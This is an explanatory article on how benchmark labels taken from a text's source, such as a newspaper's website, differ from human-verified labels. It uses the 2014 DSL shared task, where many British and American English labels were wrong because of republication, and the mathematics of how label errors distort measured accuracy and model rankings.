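# Source Labels and Human-Verified Labels in Machine-Learning Benchmarks

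## What a source label records and what a benchmark claims to test

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a reference answer, that lets researchers compare different programs on the same task. A human-verified label is a reference answer that people gave or confirmed by examining the item itself. Having people examine every item is slow and expensive, so benchmark makers can instead use source labels, which are reference answers based on the website, publisher or collection an item came from. For example, they might label a sentence as Brazilian Portuguese because it came from a news site whose address ends in .br, or an article as conservative because it came from a newspaper with a conservative reputation.

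A benchmark's target category is the property it claims to test. For the Portuguese sentences, this is the language variety, meaning a national form of a language, such as Brazilian or European Portuguese. A text's web address is often good evidence of its variety, but variety depends on how the text is worded, not on where it is hosted. A benchmark with source labels treats the address as proof of the variety.

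### Datasets, classifiers and scores

A label is the correct answer attached to an example. In spam detection, an example used in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the examples are e-mails and the labels are "spam" and "not spam". A labelled dataset is a collection of examples with their labels. Researchers usually divide it into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well the program handles items it has not seen. With 1,000 labelled sentences, they might train on 900 and test on 100.

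A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed list of categories. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (Jauhiainen, Lui and colleagues, 2018) describes how a typical language classifier works. Its designers choose a way to represent text, such as counts of short runs of letters. The program builds a model of each language from the labelled training documents, measures how closely a new document fits each model, and chooses the language that fits best. It learns what makes a text Brazilian only from the documents labelled that way.

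Suppose a test set holds 100 sentences, 80 labeled Brazilian and 20 labeled European, and a classifier answers as follows.

| Label in the test set | Classifier answers "Brazilian" | Classifier answers "European" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| European | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the answer matches the label, here 76 plus 12 out of 100, or 88%. Precision and recall are calculated for a single category. The classifier answered "European" 16 times, and 12 of those answers match the label, so its precision for European is 12/16, or 0.75. The test set has 20 sentences labeled European, and the classifier identified 12 of them, so its recall is 12/20, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.67 in this case. The harmonic mean is closer to the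 lower of the two numbers, so a program that always answered "European" would have perfect recall for that category but a precision of only 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33.

Macro-averaged F1 (macro F1) is the plain average of the F1 scores of all categories. The Brazilian F1 in the table is 0.93, so the macro F1 is 0.80. Because each category counts equally, the score is low when a classifier neglects the rarer one. A program that answered "Brazilian" to everything would reach 80% accuracy on these sentences but a macro F1 of only 0.44. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that the score still shifts when the mix of categories in the test set changes, so it does not quite treat all categories alike. Some researchers also use the name macro F1 for a different formula, in which they average precision and recall over the categories and then take the harmonic mean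 of the two averages. The two formulas agree to two decimal places on the table above, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that they can differ by as much as 0.5.

All of these numbers compare the classifier's output with the labels. Measured accuracy is the share of items on which a model agrees with the benchmark's labels, and true accuracy is the share on which it gives the target category. If some labels are wrong, measured accuracy can be higher or lower than true accuracy.

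### When several people label the same item

Makers of human-verified labels commonly ask several people, the annotators, to label each item, and then report how far they agreed. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who both nearly always say "Brazilian" will agree often without reading anything. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for any number of annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

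A is the observed agreement, the average share of annotator pairs that gave an item the same label. C is the agreement expected if the annotators had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose three annotators label ten sentences as Brazilian or European. They are unanimous on six and split two to one on the other four, where only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. A is then (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10, or 0.73. If 60% of all the labels are Brazilian and 40% European, C is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, and kappa is 0.44. If the pattern of splits stays the same but Brazilian is the majority choice on all ten sentences, A stays at 0.73, C rises to 0.77, and kappa falls to −0.15. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns of this sensitivity to unequal categories and adds that there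 are no universally accepted thresholds for calling a value "moderate" or "substantial". A high kappa also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, because annotators who share a mistaken belief about a word will agree on the wrong label.

### Three facts about one article

A source label records where a text was found, but doesn't establish which variety of a language it is written in. For example, a news site in São Paulo, with a .br address, might republish a Lisbon newspaper's report about a football match. A research team collecting Brazilian text could then download the report from the São Paulo site, split it into sentences and label each one Brazilian Portuguese.

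The news report was retrieved from a Brazilian site but first published in Portugal, and its sentences differ in which variety they show. One sentence is *A equipa treinou na terça-feira*, "The team trained on Tuesday". *Equipa* is a marker, meaning a spelling, word or construction that points to one variety. It points to Portugal, since a Brazilian reporter would write *equipe* or *time*, so the Brazilian source label is wrong for this sentence. The report also quotes a visiting Brazilian coach, who says *O time está pronto*, "The team is ready". The label is right for the quotation, but only by luck, because the wording was just as Brazilian when the Lisbon newspaper published it. A third sentence, *O jogo começa às nove*, "The match starts at nine", could come from either country.

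The team's label records without error only where the team found the text. Tracing each article to its first publisher would correct the label on the sentence with *equipa*, but it would make the label on the coach's sentence wrong and would not help with the kick-off time. The place of first publication is probably a better guide to variety than the retrieval site, but a label based on it is still a source label.

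### Four problems with source labels

Inferring an item's category from its source can fail because the item came from another source, its content has no marker, or the source produces items of several categories. Even when the label is correct, the item can carry traces of its source, and a model can score well by learning those traces.

Republishing a text on another site can make its source label wrong if the two sites belong to different categories, as happened with the match report. A Rio newspaper's story that reappears in São Paulo is still labeled correctly. The risk is especially high for English because publishers in so many countries can run the same text unchanged. Republication can also put one text into a dataset several times. If five newspapers of different political leanings print the same agency report, a dataset with publisher labels may contain five near-identical articles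 with conflicting labels.

A sentence without a marker is a harder case because its label is not obviously wrong. Researchers in language identification have traditionally assumed, as Jauhiainen and colleagues explain, that labels exclude one another and that a text, or at least each segment of it, is in exactly one language. This is reasonable for Japanese and Finnish. But Brazilian and European Portuguese share most of their vocabulary and grammar, and a short sentence may contain only what they share. Such a sentence is an indeterminate item, meaning that its content does not determine which single category it belongs to. The label on *O jogo começa às nove* may be correct if the target category is the writer's nationality, though no reader could infer it from the sentence. If the target category is the variety that the wording shows, no single label is correct. A whole article is less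 likely to be indeterminate than one sentence because it has many more chances to contain a marker.

Some sources publish mixed material. A left-leaning newspaper may print a guest column by a conservative, and a site with a poor record for accuracy may publish a correct weather forecast. Tracing these articles to their first publisher would not change their labels, because neither was copied from elsewhere. Labelling by publisher assumes that every article shares the publisher's overall character. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is not always true. How much this matters depends on the category. A newspaper's national variety of language is likely to be more uniform than its opinions, and a publisher's reputation for accuracy is rather weak evidence about any one article.

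A source cue is a feature that reveals where an item came from without bearing on the target category. Baly and colleagues mention a medium's writing style, the names of its authors, and the name of the medium itself, which often appears at the start of an article. If the São Paulo site opened every story with its own name in capitals, a classifier could learn to associate that name with the label Brazilian without learning anything about Portuguese. It would do well if the test set used the same sites as the training set, but it would have no basis for labeling articles from other sites. Researchers can check for this with a held-out-source test, in which the test items come from sources absent from the training data.

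Republication, missing markers and mixed output are problems with the label, while source cues affect what a model learns from it, so they need different remedies. Relabelling every sentence by hand would not remove the site's name from the top of the page, and testing on held-out sources would not correct any labels. The problems can also hide one another. A classifier that has learned the site's name will label the *equipa* sentence Brazilian, matching the source label, and the benchmark will count that as correct. If another classifier recognises the word and classifies the sentence as European, the benchmark will count that as an error.

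### Why both kinds of label go by the name "ground truth"

Researchers often call a benchmark's reference labels its "ground truth". The term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, quote a definition from that field, which describes ground truth as information obtained by direct measurement at ground level rather than by interpreting data from a distance. For example, someone goes to a field to check whether the crop is wheat. Google defines ground truth similarly, as "Reality. The thing that actually happened."

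In practice, "ground truth" has come to describe the role a label plays in scoring a model. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, distinguishes between using the term for the best available measure of something external and using it for whatever labels human or automatic labellers have assigned. In the second, looser sense, any label that researchers score a model against qualifies, wherever it came from, which is how the term came to cover both source labels and human-verified labels. Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019), in *NELA-GT-2018*, call their ratings of news publishers "ground truth" and also recommend them as proxies for labels on individual articles. Zampieri, North and colleagues (2024), in *Language Variety Identification with True Labels*, use "ground truth" for labels derived from the place of publication and "true labels" for those they gathered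 from annotators.

A source label is a proxy, even when it is called ground truth. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for beginners, compares a proxy label to a cycling magazine subscription, since a subscriber probably owns a bicycle but may not. Such labels can still be useful. Zampieri and colleagues, who set out to replace them, grant that web domains yield a high number of accurate ones. Labelling many languages by hand requires native speakers of each, at a cost that Jauhiainen and colleagues describe as usually prohibitive, whereas a source label is available as soon as a known publisher posts an article. Someone has to examine the items to determine whether the proxy is good enough.

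Labels checked by people can also be wrong. Annotators tire, misread, or know one variety much better than the other, and a majority vote records a two-to-one split the same way as a unanimous decision. Högberg and colleagues go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction that could have turned out differently. Even if so, labels need not be equally arbitrary. The word *equipa* is evidence of European Portuguese regardless of who reads it, and a label from an annotator who has read the sentence is more likely to reflect that evidence than one based on a web address.

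Their argument is strongest where the makers of a dataset decide which answers to allow. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset, with labels drawn from a field guide, that classes mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That is the safer choice for someone deciding what to eat, but the labels no longer show which mushrooms were doubtful. Annotators who must label *O jogo começa às nove* as either Brazilian or European Portuguese will also produce a definite label with no record of any doubt.

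## Newspaper websites as labels, and the failure of the English test in 2014

Before 2014, most language-identification programs did not try to separate the national varieties of languages such as Portuguese and English. The few researchers who did try had no shared test for comparing results. They also had very little text labelled by variety, so they usually built their own collections from newspapers. A researcher could download a year of a Lisbon newspaper and a year of a São Paulo one, then label every article by country without reading any of them.

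### Why researchers chose newspapers

In *Pluricentric Languages*, a doctoral thesis on identifying language varieties automatically, Zampieri (2016) gives several reasons for using newspaper text. Newspapers print something close to a country's standard written language, with few regional forms. They also cover much the same subjects everywhere, such as politics, sport and the economy, so random samples from two countries should contain a similar mix of topics. Wikipedia was unsuitable because most of its text has no recorded country of origin, and native and non-native speakers edit the same articles.

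Early accuracy scores were high. Zampieri and Gebre (2012), in *Automatic identification of language varieties*, reported 99.8% accuracy in telling Brazilian from European Portuguese with a program that compared how often runs of four characters occur in each variety. The program reached 99.6% when it used single words instead. Zampieri and Gebre (2014), in *VarClass*, reported 99.0% with the same method on French from France and Canada, and 96.2% on Spanish from Spain and Argentina.

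These programs classified whole articles, not single sentences. All the Brazilian articles in the thesis are from one newspaper, *Folha de São Paulo*, in 2004, and all the European Portuguese articles are from another, *Diário de Notícias*, in 2008. A program could have scored just as well by learning to distinguish the two newspapers or the two years.

Zampieri tested this possibility for Spanish and English. The same program had to distinguish articles from newspapers in two different countries, and then articles from two newspapers in the same country, with 500 articles for training and 500 for testing. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

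| What the program compared | Argentina and Spain | *El País* and *El Mundo* | United States and Britain | *The Guardian* and *The Independent* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 94.8% | 61.4% | 90.3% | 72.6% |
| Runs of three characters | 94.8% | 65.4% | 96.9% | 70.7% |
| Runs of four characters | 94.4% | 72.8% | 91.1% | 78.7% |

Zampieri concludes that the program was detecting national varieties and not newspapers. The gap is large enough to show that newspaper style cannot explain the whole result. But the program could separate *The Guardian* from *The Independent* almost 79% of the time, so it had found source cues, and it could use similar cues when the newspapers come from different countries. The comparison also does not test the effect of subject matter. Both Spanish newspapers write about Madrid and both British ones about London, so place names help much more in separating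 newspapers from different countries than newspapers from the same country.

### The case for labelling by newspaper

A newspaper's website is good evidence of language variety because most newspapers employ local journalists to write for local readers. In *Exploring Methods and Resources for Discriminating Similar Languages*, Lui, Letcher and colleagues (2014) relied on a looser version of the same idea. They gathered web pages by national domain, assuming that Portuguese text under .br is mainly Brazilian and Portuguese text under .pt mainly European. They trained a word-based program on these pages and tested it on news sentences that other researchers had collected for the 2014 benchmark. The program reached a macro F1 of 0.77 over eleven languages and varieties. A program that recognised only the broader group, such as Portuguese, and guessed the variety would have scored about 0.45.

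Both sets of labels were based on the source of the text, so this test cannot show that either set was right about the wording of a particular sentence. It does show that labels from one collection carry over to another, a result that the house style of a single newspaper could hardly produce.

If the target category is the country a text comes from, the newspaper's web address may even be a better guide than a native speaker's opinion, since sentences such as *O jogo começa às nove* contain no marker of their variety. Native speakers who read sentences from the benchmark in 2015 and 2016 often could not identify the variety.

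Human labelling would also have been slow. Reading the 2014 benchmark's 273,000 sentences once, at ten seconds each, would take about 760 hours. Source labels made it possible to build the benchmark, and some errors are tolerable in training data if most of the labels are right. In 2024, Zampieri and colleagues had human labels for Portuguese and Spanish, but one of their programs still improved when they added the source-labelled sentences from 2014 to its training data.

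### The DSL Corpus Collection

That benchmark was the DSL Corpus Collection, named after the task of discriminating between similar languages. Tan, Zampieri and colleagues describe its construction in *Merging Comparable Data Sources for the Discrimination of Similar Languages*. No existing collection suited the task, so they merged parts of three rather than gather new text. The three were HC Corpora, the Leipzig Corpora Collection and SETimes, which came from a news site covering south-eastern Europe. They used only journalism, so that programs would have to distinguish languages rather than kinds of writing.

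Copyright was another reason to reuse old material. Zampieri explains in the thesis that asking every newspaper for permission was unrealistic, so the team used text that others had already released under permissive terms and published only short excerpts. Tan and colleagues also took their labels from the older collections, whose makers had recorded where each text came from.

The collection covers 13 languages and varieties in six groups. Each language or variety has 18,000 sentences for training, 2,000 for adjusting a program before the final test (the development set), and 1,000 for testing. Every sentence has at least 20 words or other units separated by spaces. Tan and colleagues drew the sentences at random and did not include the surrounding news articles. Programs and people checking the labels therefore have less context than in the earlier Portuguese experiments.

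Telling the groups apart was easy. Tan and colleagues took one language from each group and trained a simple program on runs of five characters, and it classified 5,998 of 6,000 test sentences correctly. Distinguishing languages within the same group was harder, and the same kind of program had an overall accuracy of 87.4% there.

### The 2014 competition

The organisers used the collection for a shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same problem with the same data. Zampieri (2014) announced in *Call For Participation* that each sentence was tagged with its "country of origin" and that entrants would classify the test sentences by that property. The organisers released the training data on March 20, 2014 and the unlabelled test sentences on April 21, and the teams had two days to return their answers.

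*A Report on the DSL Shared Task 2014* (Zampieri, Tan and colleagues, 2014) gives results for the eight teams that submitted answers, out of 22 that signed up. All eight entered the closed track, which allowed only the official training data, and two also entered the open track, which allowed any text. Excluding English, the top five teams in the closed track scored between 90.6% and 95.7% overall, and the other three scored 76.6%, 68.1% and 45.3%. The best closed-track accuracy for each language group was as follows.

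| Group | Languages or varieties | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian | 93.6% |
| B | Indonesian, Malay | 99.6% |
| C | Czech, Slovak | 100% |
| D | Brazilian and European Portuguese | 95.6% |
| E | Argentine and Castilian Spanish | 91.0% |
| F | British and American English | 52.4%, outside the ranking |

Zampieri and colleagues swap two of these figures in their 2024 paper, giving 91% for Portuguese and 95.6% for Spanish. The winning team's paper, *The NRC System for Discriminating Similar Languages* (Goutte, Léger and Carpuat, 2014), lists error rates of 4.4% for Portuguese and 9.05% for Spanish, which match the original report. The team's program, built at the National Research Council Canada, first identified each sentence's language group and then chose a language within it. It put only one of the 11,000 ranked test sentences in the wrong group.

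The Portuguese and Spanish scores show that the labels corresponded to something in the text, though not necessarily to language. *Experiments in Sentence Language Identification with Groups of Similar Languages* (King, Radev and Abney, 2014) lists the words most useful for predicting each label. The Portuguese words included *Portugal*, *Brasil*, *euros*, the *R* of the Brazilian currency sign, and *Lusa*, the name of Portugal's news agency. The Spanish words included *Madrid*, *Argentina* and *Rajoy*, the name of Spain's prime minister at the time. A Brazilian journalist writing about Portugal's budget would use several of the words that predicted European Portuguese.

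Names alone do not account for much of the score. When King and colleagues deleted all capitalised words except the first in each sentence, the accuracy of a word-based program fell from 93.8% to 90.7% on Portuguese and from 88.4% to 85.6% on Spanish. In 2015 the organisers tried something similar with a second test set, in which placeholders replaced most names, and the best team's overall accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 94.0%. But neither experiment removed words such as *euros*, which have no capital letter.

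King and colleagues also tried to remove differences in subject matter. They compared national editions of the Bible, which tell the same stories, and restricted their program to the words and character sequences that best separated one edition from the other. Accuracy on the news sentences then fell from 95.4% to 72.2% for Portuguese and from 86.2% to 52.1% for Spanish. They took this as a sign that the labelled news texts differed in more than language. The drop probably exaggerates the effect, since a Bible lacks much of the vocabulary in which modern varieties differ, such as words for buses and mobile phones.

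The open-track results are consistent with this. Both teams that added their own training text did worse than they had with the official data alone. King and colleagues fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and Lui and colleagues from 91.8% to 88.0%. Goutte, Léger and colleagues suggest in *Discriminating Similar Languages* (2016) that programs learn the topics and genres of a particular dataset along with its languages, and that some of what they learned from the new text did not help on the test. The official test sentences came from the same collections as the official training sentences, so learning the topics and genres of those collections helped on the closed track.

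### How the English labels failed

English scores were low before the competition began. Tan and colleagues' baseline, a simple program against which better ones could be judged, correctly classified 602 of 1,000 British sentences and 598 of 1,000 American ones. Its F1 was about 0.60 for each variety. The task report gives the baseline F1 as 0.59 for English and 0.84 for Spanish, the next lowest group. Tan and colleagues treated their result as a sign of how hard similar varieties are to separate, and did not question the labels.

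Participants soon had the same trouble. King and colleagues tried eight ways of representing the text, from pairs of letters to pairs of words, and each gave between 48% and 51% accuracy on the English development sentences. Goutte and colleagues got about 55% when they trained on nine tenths of the official data and tested on the rest. They expected British and American English to be hard to tell apart, but not that hard, so they asked two native speakers to classify a small sample. The speakers felt confident about 60% of the sentences, and on those they disagreed with the labels slightly more than half the time.

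The organisers then examined the data and traced the problem to the labels. The original collections had tagged each English text by the newspaper website it came from, not by the country that first published it. The organisers had assumed that the two would match, since they could not check 20,000 training and development sentences per language by hand. For English, the two often differed because websites in one country republished so much text from another.

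The report prints two examples that King's team had noticed. In the first, the writer discusses whether to give a batsman called North "some time in Shield cricket", meaning the Sheffield Shield, Australia's domestic cricket competition. The sentence was labelled American English because it came from the website of *The New York Times*, but an Australian publication had printed it first. Switching the label to British would not have corrected it, since the benchmark had no category for Australian English. The sentence needed to be removed or given a new category.

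The second example is an Associated Press report about minor-league baseball, datelined Athens, Ohio. It was labelled British English because it came from the sports pages of Yahoo's UK site. American English is clearly the better label, but the evidence for it is mostly the subject and the name of an American news agency. The sentence has no spelling that a British writer would avoid. In both examples the organisers were correcting the country of origin rather than judging the wording.

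The organisers responded by checking the English test sentences by hand and leaving English out of the final ranking. Teams could still submit English answers, and the open track let them train on other text. The check suggested that about 25% of the English sentences had the wrong label. This figure appears in a footnote, and the organisers do not explain how they decided that a sentence was wrong or what they did with sentences that could have come from either country. The size of the checked set is also unclear, because the report mentions 1,000 test sentences while Goutte and colleagues list 800 for each variety.

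An error rate of 25% is roughly consistent with two native speakers disagreeing with the labels about half the time, because many sentences were indeterminate. The speakers were confident about 60% of their sample and had too little evidence to judge the rest. If the label was wrong for just over half of the sentences they were confident about, then just over 30% of the whole sample was demonstrably mislabeled. That is not far from 25%, given that the sample was small and came from the training and development data. On this reading, the labels were little better than random for the sentences from which a program could have learned something.

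### Bad labels or a hard problem

Six teams submitted closed-track answers for English, and two submitted open-track answers. The checked test set produced these scores.

| Team | Track | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Open | 63.9% |
| Lui and colleagues | Open | 58.3% |
| Goutte and colleagues | Closed | 52.4% |
| LIRA | Closed | 49.3% |
| RAE | Closed | 48.1% |
| King and colleagues | Closed | 46.4% |
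| UDE | Closed | 45.1% |
| Lui and colleagues | Closed | 43.5% |

The report gives two different scores for the best of them. Its table has 63.9% for King and colleagues in the open track, but the text beneath has 69.9%. The table is more likely to be right, because it also lists the team's F-measure as 0.639.

The organisers wrote that future research should investigate whether the data alone explained the low scores or whether British and American English are also hard to tell apart. They still thought the task might be possible. The two varieties differ in spellings such as *neighbour* and *neighbor* and in words such as *rubbish* and *garbage*, and earlier researchers had separated British, Australian and Canadian English.

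A program that finds nothing useful in the text should score about 50%, but several closed-track teams did clearly worse, which difficulty alone cannot explain. If the test had 1,600 sentences, as Goutte and colleagues report, the standard deviation of a guesser's score would be 1.25 percentage points, and the lowest score, 43.5%, would be more than five standard deviations below 50%. Programs that do this badly have learned a real difference but attached the labels the wrong way round.

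After hearing from their native speakers, Goutte and colleagues had suspected that a program trained on the faulty labels might do worse than chance on more reliable ones. They therefore submitted two sets of answers, the second with every British and American answer from the first swapped. The original answers scored 47.6% and the reversed ones 52.4%, which was the only closed-track result above 50% but still within two standard deviations of guessing.

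The clearest comparison comes from Lui and colleagues, who ran the same programs on development sentences with the old labels and on test sentences after the manual check. The three programs trained on the official English data had F1 scores of about 0.55 on the old labels and between 0.40 and 0.44 on the checked ones. The scores of two programs trained only on outside text rose from 0.49 to 0.57 and 0.58. Lui and colleagues inferred that the British half of the official training data resembled the American half of the checked test more than it resembled the British half. This could happen if, for example, many American baseball reports had come from Yahoo's UK site. A program would learn that "Triple-A" was a British expression and then misclassify the baseball reports whose labels the organisers had corrected.

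The open-track scores are harder to interpret. Both teams scored above 50%, so the checked labels reflected a difference that programs could learn from other data. But the best score was far below the 91% for Spanish, which could be because the two varieties of English are hard to tell apart or because of the outside training data. King and colleagues trained on sentences from *The New York Times*, which they labelled American, and *The Guardian*, which they labelled British. These were source labels again, and one of the two newspapers ran the site that had supplied the Australian cricket sentence. The best program from Lui and colleagues learned from pages under .us and .uk, which could also include republished text.

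Results from other data suggest that American and British English can be told apart. In Zampieri's comparison of American and British newspapers, accuracy was between 90% and 97%, although the program had whole articles to read and could use the newspapers' styles. By 2024, with human labels, Zampieri and colleagues had much higher English scores than anyone had reached in 2014. When they added the 2014 English sentences to their program's training data, its results got worse, although the Portuguese and Spanish sentences had improved them. The faulty labels are therefore the main explanation for the closed-track failure. The 2014 test could not measure how difficult the task would have been with correct labels.

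The organisers concluded that anyone building such a collection should check it thoroughly, by hand if possible. They also stated that their assumption about websites had been correct for every group except English, although they described a manual check only for English. The high scores for the other groups support this claim, since no program could match 95.6% of the Portuguese labels if those labels were as unreliable as the English ones. But the English errors were discovered because there were enough of them to ruin the scores. High scores would not reveal a smaller number of republished articles, or sentences that a program classified correctly only because they mentioned euros.

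In the 2015 competition, Bulgarian and Macedonian replaced English. The organisers kept Portuguese and Spanish and continued to label them by source.

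## What measured accuracy means when labels are wrong

An estimated quarter of the 2014 English sentences had the wrong label, but how misleading the scores were also depends on whether a model makes its mistakes on those mislabeled sentences.

### Counting agreements

Let a be a model's true accuracy, e the label error rate (the share of items whose label differs from the target category), and b the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. With two categories, each item has only one wrong answer, so the model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong.

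The share of items on which at least one of them is wrong is (1 − a) + e − b, since adding the two error rates counts the shared errors twice. On the remaining items, a share of a − e + b, both are right. Adding the items on which both are wrong gives

measured accuracy = a − e + 2b

Suppose 25 of 100 sentences have wrong labels, and a model misclassifies ten sentences, four of them among those 25. Its predictions match 69 of the 75 correct labels and four of the 25 wrong ones, so its measured accuracy is 73%. The formula gives the same result, 90 − 25 + 8 = 73.

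With three or more categories, the model and the label can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula no longer holds exactly. But for any number of categories, measured and true accuracy differ by at most e. Agreeing with a correct label is the same as being right, so the two can differ only on items with wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a model's measured accuracy is 90%, its true accuracy is between 85% and 95%.

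A model can agree with correct labels on at most 1 − e of the items, so any measured accuracy above that comes from agreeing with wrong labels. Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, calculates this ceiling for a dataset that tests whether a program can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. The labels are estimated to be about 97.1% accurate, based on 197 clips that one person listened to, so a program that scored much higher would be repeating labelling errors. Above the ceiling, each extra point of measured accuracy lowers the highest possible true accuracy by a point. If 25% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.25), a model that measures 90% has a true accuracy of at most 85%, and one that measures 100% has a true accuracy of exactly 75%.

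### When the errors are unrelated

The simplest assumption is that a model is just as likely to err on an item with a wrong label as on one with a correct label. Then b = (1 − a)e, and the formula becomes

measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

With e = 0.25, a perfect model scores 75% and a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 70%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from ten points to five, but the better model still scores higher.

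Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves the same relation in terms of error rates and credits it to Angluin and Laird, who studied random label errors in the 1980s. On average, the models keep the same order at any label error rate below one half. The proof assumes two categories and the same probability of a wrong label for every item, whatever its content or true category.

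The smaller gap makes it harder to tell models apart, so a test with wrong labels needs more items. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisily labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item, assuming a known error rate and unrelated errors. They found that the number can be surprisingly low at realistic error rates. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the formula above implies about nine items when 25% of the labels are wrong, but only about 1.7 when 5% are wrong, so cheap labels can still save money at the lower rate.

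A model can also be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from users or outside adjudicators contain more errors than the best spam filters make, even when the filters were trained on the same kind of labels. They recommend such labels for training but warn against using them to score the filters. If a filter misclassifies 1% of messages, 3% of the labels are wrong, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the filter's measured error is about 3.9%, most of it due to the wrong labels.

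### When the model repeats the labels' mistakes

Source labels often violate the assumption that errors are unrelated. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, expects a classifier and its reference data to share errors when both use the same or a similar labelling process. In a source-labelled benchmark, the training and test labels usually come from the same websites, so a program that learns a site's house style can repeat the site's label on every foreign report the site republished.

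In the extreme case, a model reproduces the source label every time. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, b is 0.25, and the model's measured accuracy is 100% while its true accuracy is 75%.

| Model, with e = 0.25 | True accuracy | Both model and label wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the target category | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the labels' errors | 90% | 2.5% | 70% |
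| Always reproduces the source label | 75% | 25% | 100% |

On the benchmark, the less accurate of the last two models scores 30 points higher than the other. It also outscores the perfect model.

In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated the effect of this overlap at a lower error rate, and the results match the formula. When 10% of the reference labels were wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% had a measured accuracy of 74% if its errors were unrelated to the label errors, and 90% if it repeated every label error.

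Label errors can distort measures for a single category much more than they distort accuracy, because the bound of e does not apply to these measures. In the same simulation, with only one case in ten truly positive, the classifier's true precision for the positive category was 0.31, but its measured precision was 0.65 when the errors overlapped. Foody also used labels with 30% overlapping error to test a classifier that was no better than a coin toss. Its measured Matthews correlation coefficient was as high as 0.65, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score expected from a coin toss.

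With two categories, the measured gap between two models equals the true gap plus twice the difference in b, the share of the test on which a model repeats a wrong label. A model that is four percentage points less accurate than another will therefore score higher if its b is more than two points larger. When nothing is known about how often each model repeats wrong labels, only a measured gap of more than 2e guarantees the order, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. In 2014, Zampieri and colleagues reported 95.6% for the best team on Portuguese and 94.8% for the second, an order that is certain to be right only if fewer than 0.4% of the labels were wrong.

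There is a reasonable argument for worrying less about how label errors affect rankings. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently language models write code, uses automatically produced labels, about 16% of which are wrong. It points out that a wrong label is wrong for every model, so most of its effect cancels when two models are compared. Treating label errors as independent between models overstates the uncertainty about the gap between their scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3.

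The argument works if the models repeat the wrong labels about equally often. That assumption may be reasonable for similar models with similar training, but a model that has learned newspapers' house styles will repeat many more wrong source labels than one that has learned spelling. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined rankings of real image classifiers by removing correctly labelled pictures from test sets, so that wrong labels made up a growing share. It concludes that when label errors are common, the model with the highest measured accuracy is less likely to be the best one.

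### Correcting a score

If the errors are unrelated, the formula can be turned round to estimate true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

The correction requires a value for e, which researchers can estimate by having people check a sample of the labels. It can move the estimate further from the true accuracy if the model and the labels tend to be wrong on the same items. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated a medical test that was right for 80% of patients and a reference test that was right for 90%. In one scenario, the tests' errors were correlated, and both tests would be wrong for 7% of patients, compared with 2% if the errors were unrelated. The measured accuracy would then be 84%, and the correction would raise it to 92.5%, further from the true 80%. All the correction methods in the study performed poorly when the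 errors were correlated.

*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) describes an earlier comparison by Holodnak and colleagues, which also found that estimates that assume independence become less reliable as the dependence between labellers grows. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate that hold even if the labellers are not independent. For a source-labelled benchmark, such a range is easier to defend than a single corrected score.

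### Errors that depend on the category or the text

Researchers distinguish three kinds of label error. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) define them by whether the chance of a wrong label is the same for every item, differs between true categories, or depends on the item's content. They put errors from automatic labelling rules in the last group. For example, a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant" makes mistakes on particular kinds of review. Errors from republication similarly depend on content, because some stories, such as sports reports from news agencies, are republished more than others.

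If the error rate differs between categories, a ranking can be wrong even when the models do not repeat the labels' mistakes. Suppose a balanced test mislabels 40% of its American sentences and 10% of its British ones, so that e is again 0.25. One model recognises 95% of the American sentences and 80% of the British ones, for a true accuracy of 87.5%. A second recognises 65% and 95%, for a true accuracy of 80%. If the models' errors are unrelated to the label errors within each variety, the first model's measured accuracy is 66.5% and the second's is 69.5%. The ranking reverses because the American labels are so unreliable that recognising American English adds little to measured accuracy.

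A single overall error rate can hide differences in accuracy between types of label. Santhoshkumar first labelled pauses in telephone calls by rule, treating a turn as finished if the other person then spoke and unfinished if the pause fell inside a segment of the transcript. A listener who did not see the labels agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels in the sample but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones. The second rule depended on where a transcriber chose to end a segment, which was a poor proxy for whether the speaker had finished.

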